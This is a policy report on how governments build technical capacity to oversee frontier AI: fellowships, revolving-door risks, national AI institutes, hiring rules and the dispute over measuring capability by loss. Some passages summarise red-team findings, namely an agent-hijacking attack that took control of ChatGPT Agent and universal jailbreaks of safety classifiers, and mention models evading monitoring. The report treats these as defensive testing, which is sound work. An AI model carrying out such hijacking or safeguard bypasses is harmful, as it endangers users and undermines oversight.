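American agencies can already extend Tech Force appointments to four years, but the Department of Commerce specifies that fellows have no right to a federal job afterwards. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in November that a House bill would give them a faster route to one. If 500 fellows joined each year and 87 percent stayed for two years after their fellowship, the same share as remained after the latest Digital Corps programme, agencies would have 1,870 people in post, of whom 1,620 would be useful. The real number would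 probably be lower, because Tech Force's partner companies have agreed to consider former fellows for jobs and some recruits surely see the programme as a way into industry.

LawAI proposes that the White House let agencies hire former fellows without an open competition within three years of finishing their fellowship. This could suit AI oversight, because a former fellow could spend two years at a university or company, catch up with the newest models and then return. A 2025 bill to revive the Presidential Management Fellows would offer fellows a path to permanent jobs and more than 80 hours of formal training a year, according to the Office of Senator Kim's *PMF Bill One Pager* (2025). Eighty hours would be enough to teach a generalist fellow to interpret a model test properly, if the agency used them for that.

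Even a much better retention rate would not make up for the people the government has lost. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left federal jobs in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW. Agencies hired only about 2,000, for a net loss of 17,228, according to FedManager. The 500 people in Tech Force replace about 3 percent of that loss. Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent* that the administration had forced out thousands of technologists and lost critical knowledge of how institutions work. The government's chief information officer, quoted by FedManager, said there had been no major disruption to government systems.

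Both could be right. Most of the people who left ran networks, software or telecommunications, and probably few had ever judged a frontier model, so the direct loss to AI oversight may be small. But they also knew how their agencies worked and could have taught newcomers. Without them, fellows may take longer than the estimated six months to become useful. The system can keep running despite this loss, so a lack of outages would not rule it out.

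### Fellows in Congress and officials at Imperial

Congress decides what powers federal agencies have over AI models, but it has long been short of technical staff. In 2015, only seven of about 3,500 congressional staffers had formal technical training, according to FedScoop's *TechCongress to place 120 more technologists with lawmakers* (2022). TechCongress, a non-profit, pays technologists to work in congressional offices for a year. Its 2026 programme began with 16 fellows, whose subjects include AI, privacy and cybersecurity (TechCongress, 2026).

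These fellows' work bears on oversight more directly than most federal technology projects do. They write legislation and prepare hearings and investigations, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. TechCongress says past fellows supported a 2023 Senate bill that would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and certify the safety of riskier ones. A fellow who understood model tests could have pointed out that a company's own certificate is reliable only if the tests behind it are. In 2022 the organisers hoped that about 40 of their next 120 fellows would become permanent staff, which would still mean two-thirds taking their knowledge of Congress elsewhere.

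India has a partial equivalent in the Legislative Assistants to Members of Parliament Fellowship, through which PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit, places young graduates with members of parliament for about a year. The fellows research bills and prepare questions, but the scheme does not select for technical knowledge. The government's IndiaAI Fellowship funds students' AI research but does not place them in ministries.

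The AI Policy Fellowship at Imperial College London is for serving officials, who keep their jobs while they take part. In 2025, twenty senior civil servants took part over nine months. They attended four sessions in person, and each did a research project guided by academic mentors. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes their shared question as how government can use AI effectively and responsibly. At the final session, fellows presented work on subjects such as the civil service workforce, exports of AI for health care, and language models that summarise evidence. The project closest to oversight was about how AI that explains its outputs could suit systems where failure is dangerous.

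Some of the teaching would help an overseer more than the project titles suggest. Government analysts taught the fellows to record how well a task was going before they introduced AI, to compare randomly chosen cases where possible, and to ask staff how long a task took last week rather than how much time AI saves.

Imperial's account of the programme quotes a mentor who found it valuable, which is reaction-level evidence from a teacher rather than a participant.

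### When the expert has another loyalty

The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them. Tech Force launched with 29 partner companies, including Google Public Sector, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to OPM, which has since added others. Partner companies may nominate their own employees as fellows. A fellow who expects to return to one of these companies might be lenient towards it, or too severe towards its competitors. Even an honest fellow could regard her employer's way of testing as normal, because it is the only one she has seen.

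CREW, a government ethics watchdog, asked OPM's deputy inspector general to investigate apparent conflicts of interest in Tech Force. Its request, *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, raises questions about Kupor's financial interests and his part in choosing the partner companies, but does not establish that anyone broke a rule.

Funders can create a less direct conflict of interest. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. In 2023 Politico reported that much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with personal and financial ties to leading AI companies and a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards those risks, and towards licensing rules that might protect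 the largest developers. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the funder directed fellows' work. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because an adviser who sincerely worries about catastrophe may write the same memo as one who repeats a funder's priorities. Congress could reduce the risk by paying for technical fellows itself.

In the US, Tech Force fellows are federal employees, so the law bars them from working on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Fellows from partner companies must resign or take unpaid leave. Many technology workers are owed shares that they will receive over several years, and the programme expects fellows to be able to keep them. LawAI warns that ethics officials may have to examine these arrangements case by case, and that the uncertainty could deter senior managers, who have the most to lose.

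Under these safeguards, a fellow on leave from OpenAI could not help decide whether OpenAI's safety tests are adequate. She might also have to stay out of decisions to delay a rival's model, since OpenAI would probably benefit. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the safeguards could exclude her from most of the decisions for which her knowledge is valuable.

After leaving, federal officials above a certain salary may not lobby their former agency for a year. The Tech Force posts at Commerce are mostly at the second-highest grade of the main federal pay scale, too low for this restriction to apply. No former official may ever represent a company before the government in a specific case she worked on. Neither rule stops her from telling a new employer in general terms how the government tests models.

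### Evidence from the revolving door

Researchers have studied the movement of staff between regulators and industry, known as the revolving door, for much longer in finance than in AI. One theory is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them. Another is that regulators work harder because a reputation for skill gets them hired.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested both theories on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They followed 336 of its lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally been tougher, by measures such as the damages they recovered and whether they named a chief executive as a defendant. But the researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

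In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American banking regulators. More regulators moved to industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. This suggests that banks were hiring people who understood demanding rules. Hiring for expertise is less sinister than buying favours, but it could tempt regulators to make rules so complicated that only they can explain them.

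Evidence from patent offices is less reassuring. The work there also looks more like judging AI models, since examiners assess companies' technical claims. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Later inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests they were weaker.

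AI oversight probably resembles the patent office more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An SEC lawyer can demonstrate her skill by winning a case in public, and she usually moves to a law firm with many clients. When an official asks an AI developer for another test, the public sees little of her skill, and only a handful of companies may want to hire her for her knowledge of frontier models. Governments could give officials a stronger incentive to be tough by publishing the reasoning behind oversight decisions and naming the specialists who contributed.

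Civil services can also choose carefully what work they give to secondees and fellows. A fellow from an AI company can teach officials how testing teams operate, or help design a test before anyone knows which company's model will face it. For a judgement about a named company, a university researcher on secondment is usually a safer choice, if the company does not fund her laboratory. If only a company's employee has the necessary knowledge, she can explain the evidence to the official in charge, and a specialist with no stake in the company can check her explanation.

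## Specialist AI institutes inside government

All four governments have set up specialist institutes so that they have technical staff who can check companies' evidence. These government-backed bodies test and study advanced AI, but otherwise have little in common. Only the British and American institutes have announced that they test frontier models before release.

| Institute | Staff | Budget | Legal footing | Access to frontier models | Published output |
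|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | Roughly £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the science department, with no statute of its own | Voluntary, including before release | Model tests, research, free testing software |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No count found | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Part of the Commerce Department; a bill would put it into law | Voluntary agreements, including before release | Largely tests of Chinese open models |
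| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No count found | S$50 million for its host centre, from 2022 | Based at a university | No pre-release agreement found | Joint tests with other countries' institutes |
| India AI Safety Institute | No count found | About $2.4 million over five years for the wider programme (2024) | A network of institutions under a government programme | No pre-release agreement found | Research on bias, deepfakes and similar problems |

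The UK institute's recruitment notices give different staff numbers. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a notice that closed on 6 April 2026 and uses the institute's former name, gives around 250. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, from June, gives approximately 200, and the table uses that figure because it is newer. The institute may have shrunk, or the two notices may have counted contractors and secondees differently.

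The British budget is also an estimate. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the American centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the figure of an extra £120 million but does not say how many years the money must last.

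Paying 100 technical staff £145,000 each, the top rate in the UK institute's recent job notices, would cost £14.5 million a year. That is about a quarter of the institute's budget, so salaries are not its main expense. It can spend much of the rest on computing and outside research, and has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. At the same salary, the American centre's entire budget would cover about 50 people, with nothing left for computing.

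In 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already researched ways to make digital systems trustworthy. The institute helped lead an exercise, published in 2025, in which several countries tested openly available models in ten languages, including Malay and Telugu. They found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. An official who is shown 300 trials without a failure, all using short English questions, could cite that result as a reason to request tests in other languages.

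India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that coordinates work at universities and other partners. Its money comes from the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, a part that received about 0.2 percent of the mission's budget in 2024. A network like this can fund good research on Indian languages and forms of bias. But it is poorly placed to test an unreleased model at short notice, because a developer would want to share the model with one secure team rather than a dozen laboratories.

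### A centre without a director

The American centre's troubles in 2026 show how fragile an institute can be when no law establishes it. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run the centre since.

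In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give the centre more influence and money. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings. Officials elsewhere in government would then have less reason to trust a reassuring result.

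Congress may write the centre into law. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits later spending, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, so it could still be short of testers even with more funding.

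NIST also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's tasks. This can conflict with testing, because the centre may find a serious flaw in an American model and also represent the United States in opposing a foreign rule designed to catch that flaw.

The Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that Congress began asking why in August. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and incident-response guidance that carries the centre's new name. But most of the model tests on that list concern Chinese models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. The public sees much less of what the centre finds in unreleased American models, where its access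 is most unusual.

### Hiring inside civil service rules

British civil servants normally win their posts through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) how the UK institute obtained an exception. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. They agreed on the following process.

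1. The science department makes a business case. It argued that the institute had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked the necessary AI skills.
2. The Commission grants an exception under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which allows one when the needs of the civil service justify it. The exception gives the department specialist skills for a fixed period.
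3. Instead of considering each person separately, the Commission issues a "class approval". This lets the institute appoint a limited number of people, provided that it keeps to set conditions on the type of role and the method of selection.
4. The institute assesses each candidate through several technical and behavioural interviews.
5. The institute reports on its appointments, and the Commission checks that they met the conditions. After a successful pilot, the Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could make.

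The approval removes the open competition but keeps the assessment, which is quite demanding. Candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise at home, and then have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Candidates for a programme manager's job advertised in August 2026 also had to defend their work test to someone who already did the job. As in the American hiring pilots, specialists assess the candidates.

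Not every post uses the exception. The department advertised the director's job in June under the ordinary rules of open competition.

Pay needed a separate solution, because the institute competes with AI companies and civil service salaries are far lower. It adds a technical allowance to a base salary, and staff can spend the allowance as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the August notice, gives these rates:

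| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The government already has a special pay framework for digital and data staff, but the institute places this job outside it, saying the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI.

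### What the exception buys and costs

The case for these arrangements is that they helped the institute recruit. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few of them would have gone through a normal civil service competition for a salary of £47,355. It can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas its non-technical staff must meet the usual nationality rules. This matters because many of the best researchers in the field are not British.

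The evidence is limited because the Commission's article is a regulator's account of its own success and gives no figures for how many people the institute appointed this way, how long each appointment took or how many stayed.

A Level 3 specialist who receives the allowance earns between 63 and 88 percent more than a colleague on the same base salary without it. At Level 7 the allowance nearly doubles the base. The advertised salary for the director was £100,000 to £162,500. A director at the top of that range would earn more than any of the specialists, but one at the bottom would earn £45,000 less than some of the people she leads. The government pays pension contributions only on the base, which narrows the gap. Including those contributions, a Level 7 specialist receives about £166,600 and a director on £100,000 about £129,000, a difference of 29 percent.

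Policy officials who work alongside the specialists get no such allowance, though they must understand the specialists' work well enough to explain it to a minister. If they become good at this, the easiest way for them to get a large pay rise is to leave. A smaller allowance for generalists who pass a test like the hospital case would cost little, because there are few of them.

Exceptions also carry a risk of favouritism. An organisation that can skip open competition may hire people its staff already know, who may share their assumptions about which AI risks matter. The UK institute searches for candidates, including at conferences and in the AI safety community, but its public advertisements and interviews reduce this risk. Publishing the results helps less, because the Commission lists individual exceptions only for directors and above (Pay Band 2 and higher). The highest technical base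 salary is below £81,000, where deputy director pay starts, so the published list probably leaves out nearly all the specialists.

The institute can make an offer quickly, but the programme manager needs a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK. The most sensitive clearance usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to the UK may be able to start on some projects but have to wait years for others.

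Because exceptions last for a fixed period, the institute also has to keep replacing people and, like any short-term scheme, loses time while new staff learn the job. Its leaders have been leaving too, and its careers page describes both its chief scientist and its research director as former. Jade Leung, who helped devise the hiring process, stepped back at the end of September 2026 from her full-time roles as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, two of the most important technical posts in British AI policy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she did so because of personal circumstances and still advises the institute. The next director is expected to stay for at least three years, but the contract does not require it.

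### Access on the developers' terms

The institutes' most valuable asset is early access to models, which developers control. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the US centre had completed more than 40 model tests, some on unreleased models, according to Executive Gov. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

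That detail greatly affects what a test can establish. Suppose a model refuses to write an attack on a power station. With its safeguards in place, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked the request. If she removes the safeguards and the model still fails, despite good tools and plenty of time, she has some evidence that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, and she needs a second test of how easily an attacker can get round them. Members of the public and most officials can run only this second type of test, because they cannot remove the safeguards.

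A developer that dislikes a finding can be slower to share its next model. Even if neither government gives in to this pressure, testers who want to keep their access may soften a sentence or drop a paragraph without being asked. The director's job notice acknowledges this tension in its call for someone capable of "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust". The October package that gave the institute £120 million also created a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models it tests.

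An institute can test models that anyone can download without asking permission, which partly reduces its dependence on developers. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If American developers withdrew all special access, the institute could still use downloadable models to learn roughly what closed ones had been able to do a few months before. That would be too late to warn anyone before the first model with a new ability was released.

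### What the tests have changed

The UK institute's director notice credits it with "concrete safety improvements" but names none. The best support comes from the developers.

In September 2025 OpenAI described how the American centre had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. The testers found two weaknesses that seemed useless at first because other protections blocked them. They then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It let the attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

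OpenAI also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen detailed reports on ways to bypass the safeguards meant to stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others led to changes in how the company enforced its rules or trained the software that screens for dangerous content.

Anthropic gave a similar account in the same month. Testers from both governments examined its classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They found, among other flaws, a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets many different forbidden requests past the safeguards. Blocking only that method would not have stopped close variations, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards.

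These are the strongest examples of a government model test making a product safer. The companies had little to gain from inventing flaws in their own products, so the fixes very probably happened. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and nobody has published how many of the American centre's 40-odd tests led to a fix or how many warnings developers ignored. The companies' own testing might also have found some of the flaws anyway.

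In all three cases, too, the developer decided what to do. A critic could call this free security consulting. The work is useful and benefits the public, but it does not show that an official made a better oversight decision.

Improvement from one model to the next is harder to credit to anyone in particular. The UK institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute's earlier reports may explain some of that improvement, as may the companies' own safety teams and competition for nervous business customers.

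The clearest case of a minister acting came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, read a committee of MPs parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

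Burnham then set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. He said the intervention had come from the institute as well as from talks with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

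The letter clearly influenced what Burnham said that day, but it was not the only cause. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and Liam Byrne pointed out that his own committee had proposed similar principles two weeks earlier. The letter summarised a broad body of evidence, so Burnham was not responding to the result of any one model test. His principles do not yet oblige any company to do anything.

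Many other results have been published, but no public record links them to a regulator's decision or a developer's fix, though they may well have influenced officials in private. These include the American centre's assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, the UK institute's comparison of open and closed models, and its study in the journal *Science* of how AI persuades people. Even if a developer fixed a downloadable model, the fix would not reach the copies people already have. The UK institute has had a different kind of effect through Inspect, its free testing software, which researchers around the world now use to run their own tests.

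There appears to be no published case of a British regulator opening an investigation, or a minister delaying a release, because of a government model test. This is not surprising, because access to models is voluntary and formal powers are few. Such a case would still be the best evidence that the institutes improve oversight as well as products.

### How generalists learn from specialists

None of the four institutes has announced a regular course to teach the generalists who make oversight decisions how to judge tests of AI models. Whatever these officials learn from the specialists comes mostly from briefings and from working near them.

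The UK institute is built for the second of these. It mixes researchers who would otherwise work at AI companies with experienced civil servants, and it has its own policy and national security teams. Two equal leaders run it. The chief research officer is in charge of the science, and the director is responsible for policy, security and operations. The director must give ministers technically sound, "decision-ready" advice, and so has to understand the research too. Under the job notice, candidates can qualify by showing that they learn technical subjects quickly, so a very able generalist could get the job and learn a great deal in it.

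Programme managers do some of the same work at a lower level. They help researchers turn vague questions into defined projects, and they discuss the technical results with other departments. According to the August notice, they need not be machine learning researchers but should have their own sense of what a good experiment looks like. This is a fair description of technical judgement, and the institute tests for it before hiring anyone.

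A generalist probably learns more from a posting to the institute than from a briefing, because she can watch results change as testers improve their elicitation methods. A model that fails a hacking task might pass it a few days later, after someone gives it a better tool. She could also draft the summary for ministers and have the testers correct it.

If the institute gave 20 of its roughly 100 non-technical posts to generalists who stayed for two years and then returned to other departments, ten would leave each year. Within five years, these former staff could fill all 50 of the posts imagined earlier for officials who respond to frontier developers, if the civil service sent them there. Under normal rotation, many would end up in transport or pensions instead. The institute would also have less continuity, because it would constantly be training newcomers.

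America's centre may teach a few very senior people, if the three officials who move to the White House explain model tests to the staff around them. But this is an inefficient way to teach, because a tiny organisation loses three of its leaders. Singapore's institute is in a university, which suits formal teaching. It could run a two-day course for officers about to rotate into AI policy, alongside the Civil Service College's general programme. India could use its partner universities in the same way. They are spread across the country, which is useful because state governments may eventually make many oversight decisions.

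### One institute or a team in every regulator

UK regulators also employ technical staff. Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technology experts, around 60 of them in AI. That is on the same scale as the AI Security Institute's technical staff, but most of Ofcom's experts work on different problems, such as how platforms recommend or remove content. The Competition and Markets Authority has a data and technology unit, and the Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme to help firms try out AI systems.

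Unlike the institute, regulators' teams have legal powers to back up their questions. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, investigated My AI, a chatbot that Snap had added to its messaging app Snapchat. It issued a preliminary enforcement notice because Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, including children's. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. Officials reviewed Snap's risk assessments without testing the model, but their work was much closer to an oversight decision than anything in the institutes' published record.

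The regulator could do this because it understood both the technology and the legal duty. A central institute would have had trouble with the legal duty. If a bank, for example, uses a frontier model to advise customers on pensions, the institute can find out how often the model invents facts and how easily a user can manipulate it. But only the Financial Conduct Authority can say whether the resulting advice breaks its rules, and its staff are more likely to know how banks check advice before it reaches a customer.

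Separate teams make less sense for testing the frontier model itself. If five regulators each built a group to test unreleased models, each would need secure computers, cleared staff and an agreement with every developer. They would compete for the same few specialists, and a developer that received five requests to test the same model might reasonably accept only one. The government gave regulators £10 million in 2024 to improve their AI skills. Shared among several of them, that would hardly pay for one such group. The full sum equals about two months of the institute's current budget.

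The institute could sensibly test models while regulators test the products built on them, but passing results from the institute to regulators is difficult. Developers share unreleased models on confidential terms, so a regulator may receive only a short summary when it needs to know how the testers reached their result. Each regulator therefore needs at least one or two people who can read a full test report, and the institute's agreements with developers need to allow those people to see it. Regulators can already share what they learn through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition and financial regulators.

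Hiring rules would not hold back all regulators. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority employ their own staff outside the civil service, so they need no class approval to recruit a specialist quickly. The Competition and Markets Authority's staff are civil servants, so it might benefit from a class approval, which the Civil Service Commission has already extended to other organisations. A permanent specialist may be a poor choice for the smallest regulators, even if they can find one, because a lone AI expert has nobody to check her work, and when she resigns the regulator has no expert again. They would do better to share a few specialists employed by the institute, who could spend part of each week with them and the rest testing models.

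## Getting technical advice to the official who decides

A government can employ excellent specialists and still decide badly if their advice never reaches the right official. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C) because rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' original advice.

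### How advice gets lost

Rotation is one cause, because an official and her specialists need months to learn how to work together. She learns which of them is usually too cautious while they learn what she already understands. When she moves to another post, they have to start again with her successor.

| Service | Typical time in one post |
|---|---|
| India | About 16 months for Indian Administrative Service officers between 1980 and 2004, according to the economists Lakshmi Iyer and Anandi Mani |
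| UK | About two years for senior civil servants |
| US | Roughly two to two and a half years for senior political appointees; no comparable figure found for career officials |
| Singapore | No published average found; Administrative Service postings usually last a few years |

These figures cover different groups and periods, so they can't be used to rank the four services. India has also tried to slow transfers with 2014 rules that set a minimum of two years in many posts, though a state can move an officer sooner if a civil services board recommends it.

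Short postings make it hard for officials to learn from their decisions. If every posting lasted exactly two years, an official who made a decision at a random point in her posting would have a 50 percent chance of still being there a year later. With 16-month postings, the chance would be 25 percent. The real chances are somewhat higher because some people stay much longer than average, but many officials will leave the job before they find out whether they were right.

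Advice also changes on its way up. Suppose a tester writes, "We couldn't make the model attack a hospital network, but we had an old version and only four days." His team leader shortens this to "no attack found in limited testing", and the minister reads that "testing found no significant risk". Nobody has lied, but the minister never sees the two facts most likely to change her decision. Something similar happened with British intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier had not made clear how limited the evidence was, although the intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings.

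Even a warning that reaches the official who decides may mean different things to different readers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75 percent.

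Some specialists lack the standing to correct a bad summary. They may sit several grades below the official who decides, see the final note only after it has been sent, and have no right to send their own. Most British departments have a chief scientific adviser who can speak to ministers directly, but this adviser has to cover every science the department uses and may know little about AI.

Deadlines make this worse. A specialist who says she needs three weeks is little help to an official who must reply to a developer tomorrow. The developer will have an answer ready, and the official may rely on it because it is available. The official would do better to ask the specialist for her best judgement today and what three more weeks of testing could add.

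### A procedure for taking advice

The following procedure addresses each of these problems. Intelligence agencies already use several parts of it, but no government appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on decisions about AI.

1. The deciding official writes the question herself and names the decision that depends on it. If she asks "Is this model safe?", she will get an essay. If she asks "Should we request a three-week delay for new hacking tests?", she will get an answer she can use.
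2. Specialists answer in no more than a page. They state their confidence as a number or a range, explain what it rests on, and say what evidence would change their minds. They also approve the wording of any summary that goes to someone more senior.
3. A second team, which had no part in the answer, looks for its weakest point. The official reads the challenge in full, not the first team's account of it.
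4. The official records her decision, her reasons, any disagreement among the specialists, and what she expects to happen by a certain date.
5. On that date, someone else compares the expected result with what happened. The task belongs to a named post, so it survives when people move.

The second team should include people who really doubt the answer. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, groups produced more original ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A small institute may have too few staff for a second team, but it could ask a university or another country's institute to provide one.

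Under pressure, a ministry could complete the first four steps in a day, with perhaps three hours for the answer and one for the challenge. The fourth step will probably meet the most resistance. Officials know that a journalist or a parliamentary committee could use a wrong forecast against them, so they may write forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. Ministries can reduce this fear, but not remove it, by judging officials on the reasons they had at the time.

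### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 two leading AI companies disagreed in public about how to measure a model's power. On 22 November *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and perplexity would help measure their progress.

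Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, gives a probability to everything that could come next. Testers note the probability *p* that it gave to what actually came. Over *n* predictions:

perplexity = 1 / ⁿ√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, which they call loss.

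Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with OpenAI's own models, whose figures appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026):

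| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Three of the models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

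Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, he worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

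### What a generalist could settle

An official with no technical training could settle several points about OpenAI's proposal in an afternoon. She would see that it is not yet a rule anyone could adopt. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

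She could also find that the two sides are closer than they appear in the headlines. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and wants to add three measures: the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They mostly disagree about how much to rely on loss.

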